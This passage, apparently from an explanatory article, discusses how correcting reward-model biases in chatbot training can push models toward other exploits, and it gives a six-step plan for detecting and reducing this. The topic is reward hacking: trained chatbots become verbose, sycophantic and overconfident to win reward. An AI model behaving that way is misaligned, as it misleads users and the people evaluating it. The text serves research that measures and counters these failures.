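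Those experiments show weaker signs of substitution. With GRM, the length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks in Gemma's answers from 0.50 to 0.66, but with FsfairX the number stayed at 0.24. BiasReducer reduced both verbosity and sycophancy in trained chatbots without lowering their quality ratings, which is some evidence that a correction can avoid substitution. However, those ratings did not separately measure factual accuracy or expressed confidence, both of which got worse in the length-penalty experiment.

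To catch substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers from at least two chatbots, either by training the chatbots or by having the reward model choose the best of many answers. Developers should then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Choosing among existing answers takes much less compute than training, and a developer can do it before committing to a full training run.

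### An order of work for a small team

A team that can't afford every remedy could work in this order:

1. Make about 200 pairs that differ in a single feature, have the labeller and a few people judge them, and correct only the preferences that people don't share. Zhang and colleagues used 200 pairs per feature, enough to detect GPT-4 Turbo's strong preferences.
2. Count how often one-sided pairs favour each of those features, and balance these pairs before deleting any. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists cost Zhang and colleagues 57% of their data and several points of accuracy.
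3. When training a new reward model, use separate scores for quality and style, with the rare features grouped. For an existing reward model, try removing a direction first, because it needs no retraining and cost less than a point on RewardBench 2. Tune the strength on held-out examples.
4. Test the corrected reward model on pairs where the elaborate answer is right as well as pairs where it is wrong. The length regression on FsfairX gained 30 points on one kind and lost 29 on the other.
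5. Have the reward model choose among 64 answers from the team's own chatbot, and check the chosen answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. Include open-ended factual questions, since MMLU did not reveal the harm from the length penalty.
6. Evaluate the trained chatbot with a judge from another developer, and spend the remaining budget on human verdicts for a sample of the same comparisons. Those verdicts can calibrate the judge, which reduced GPT-4's error bias by more than half, whereas changing the prompt did not reduce it at all.
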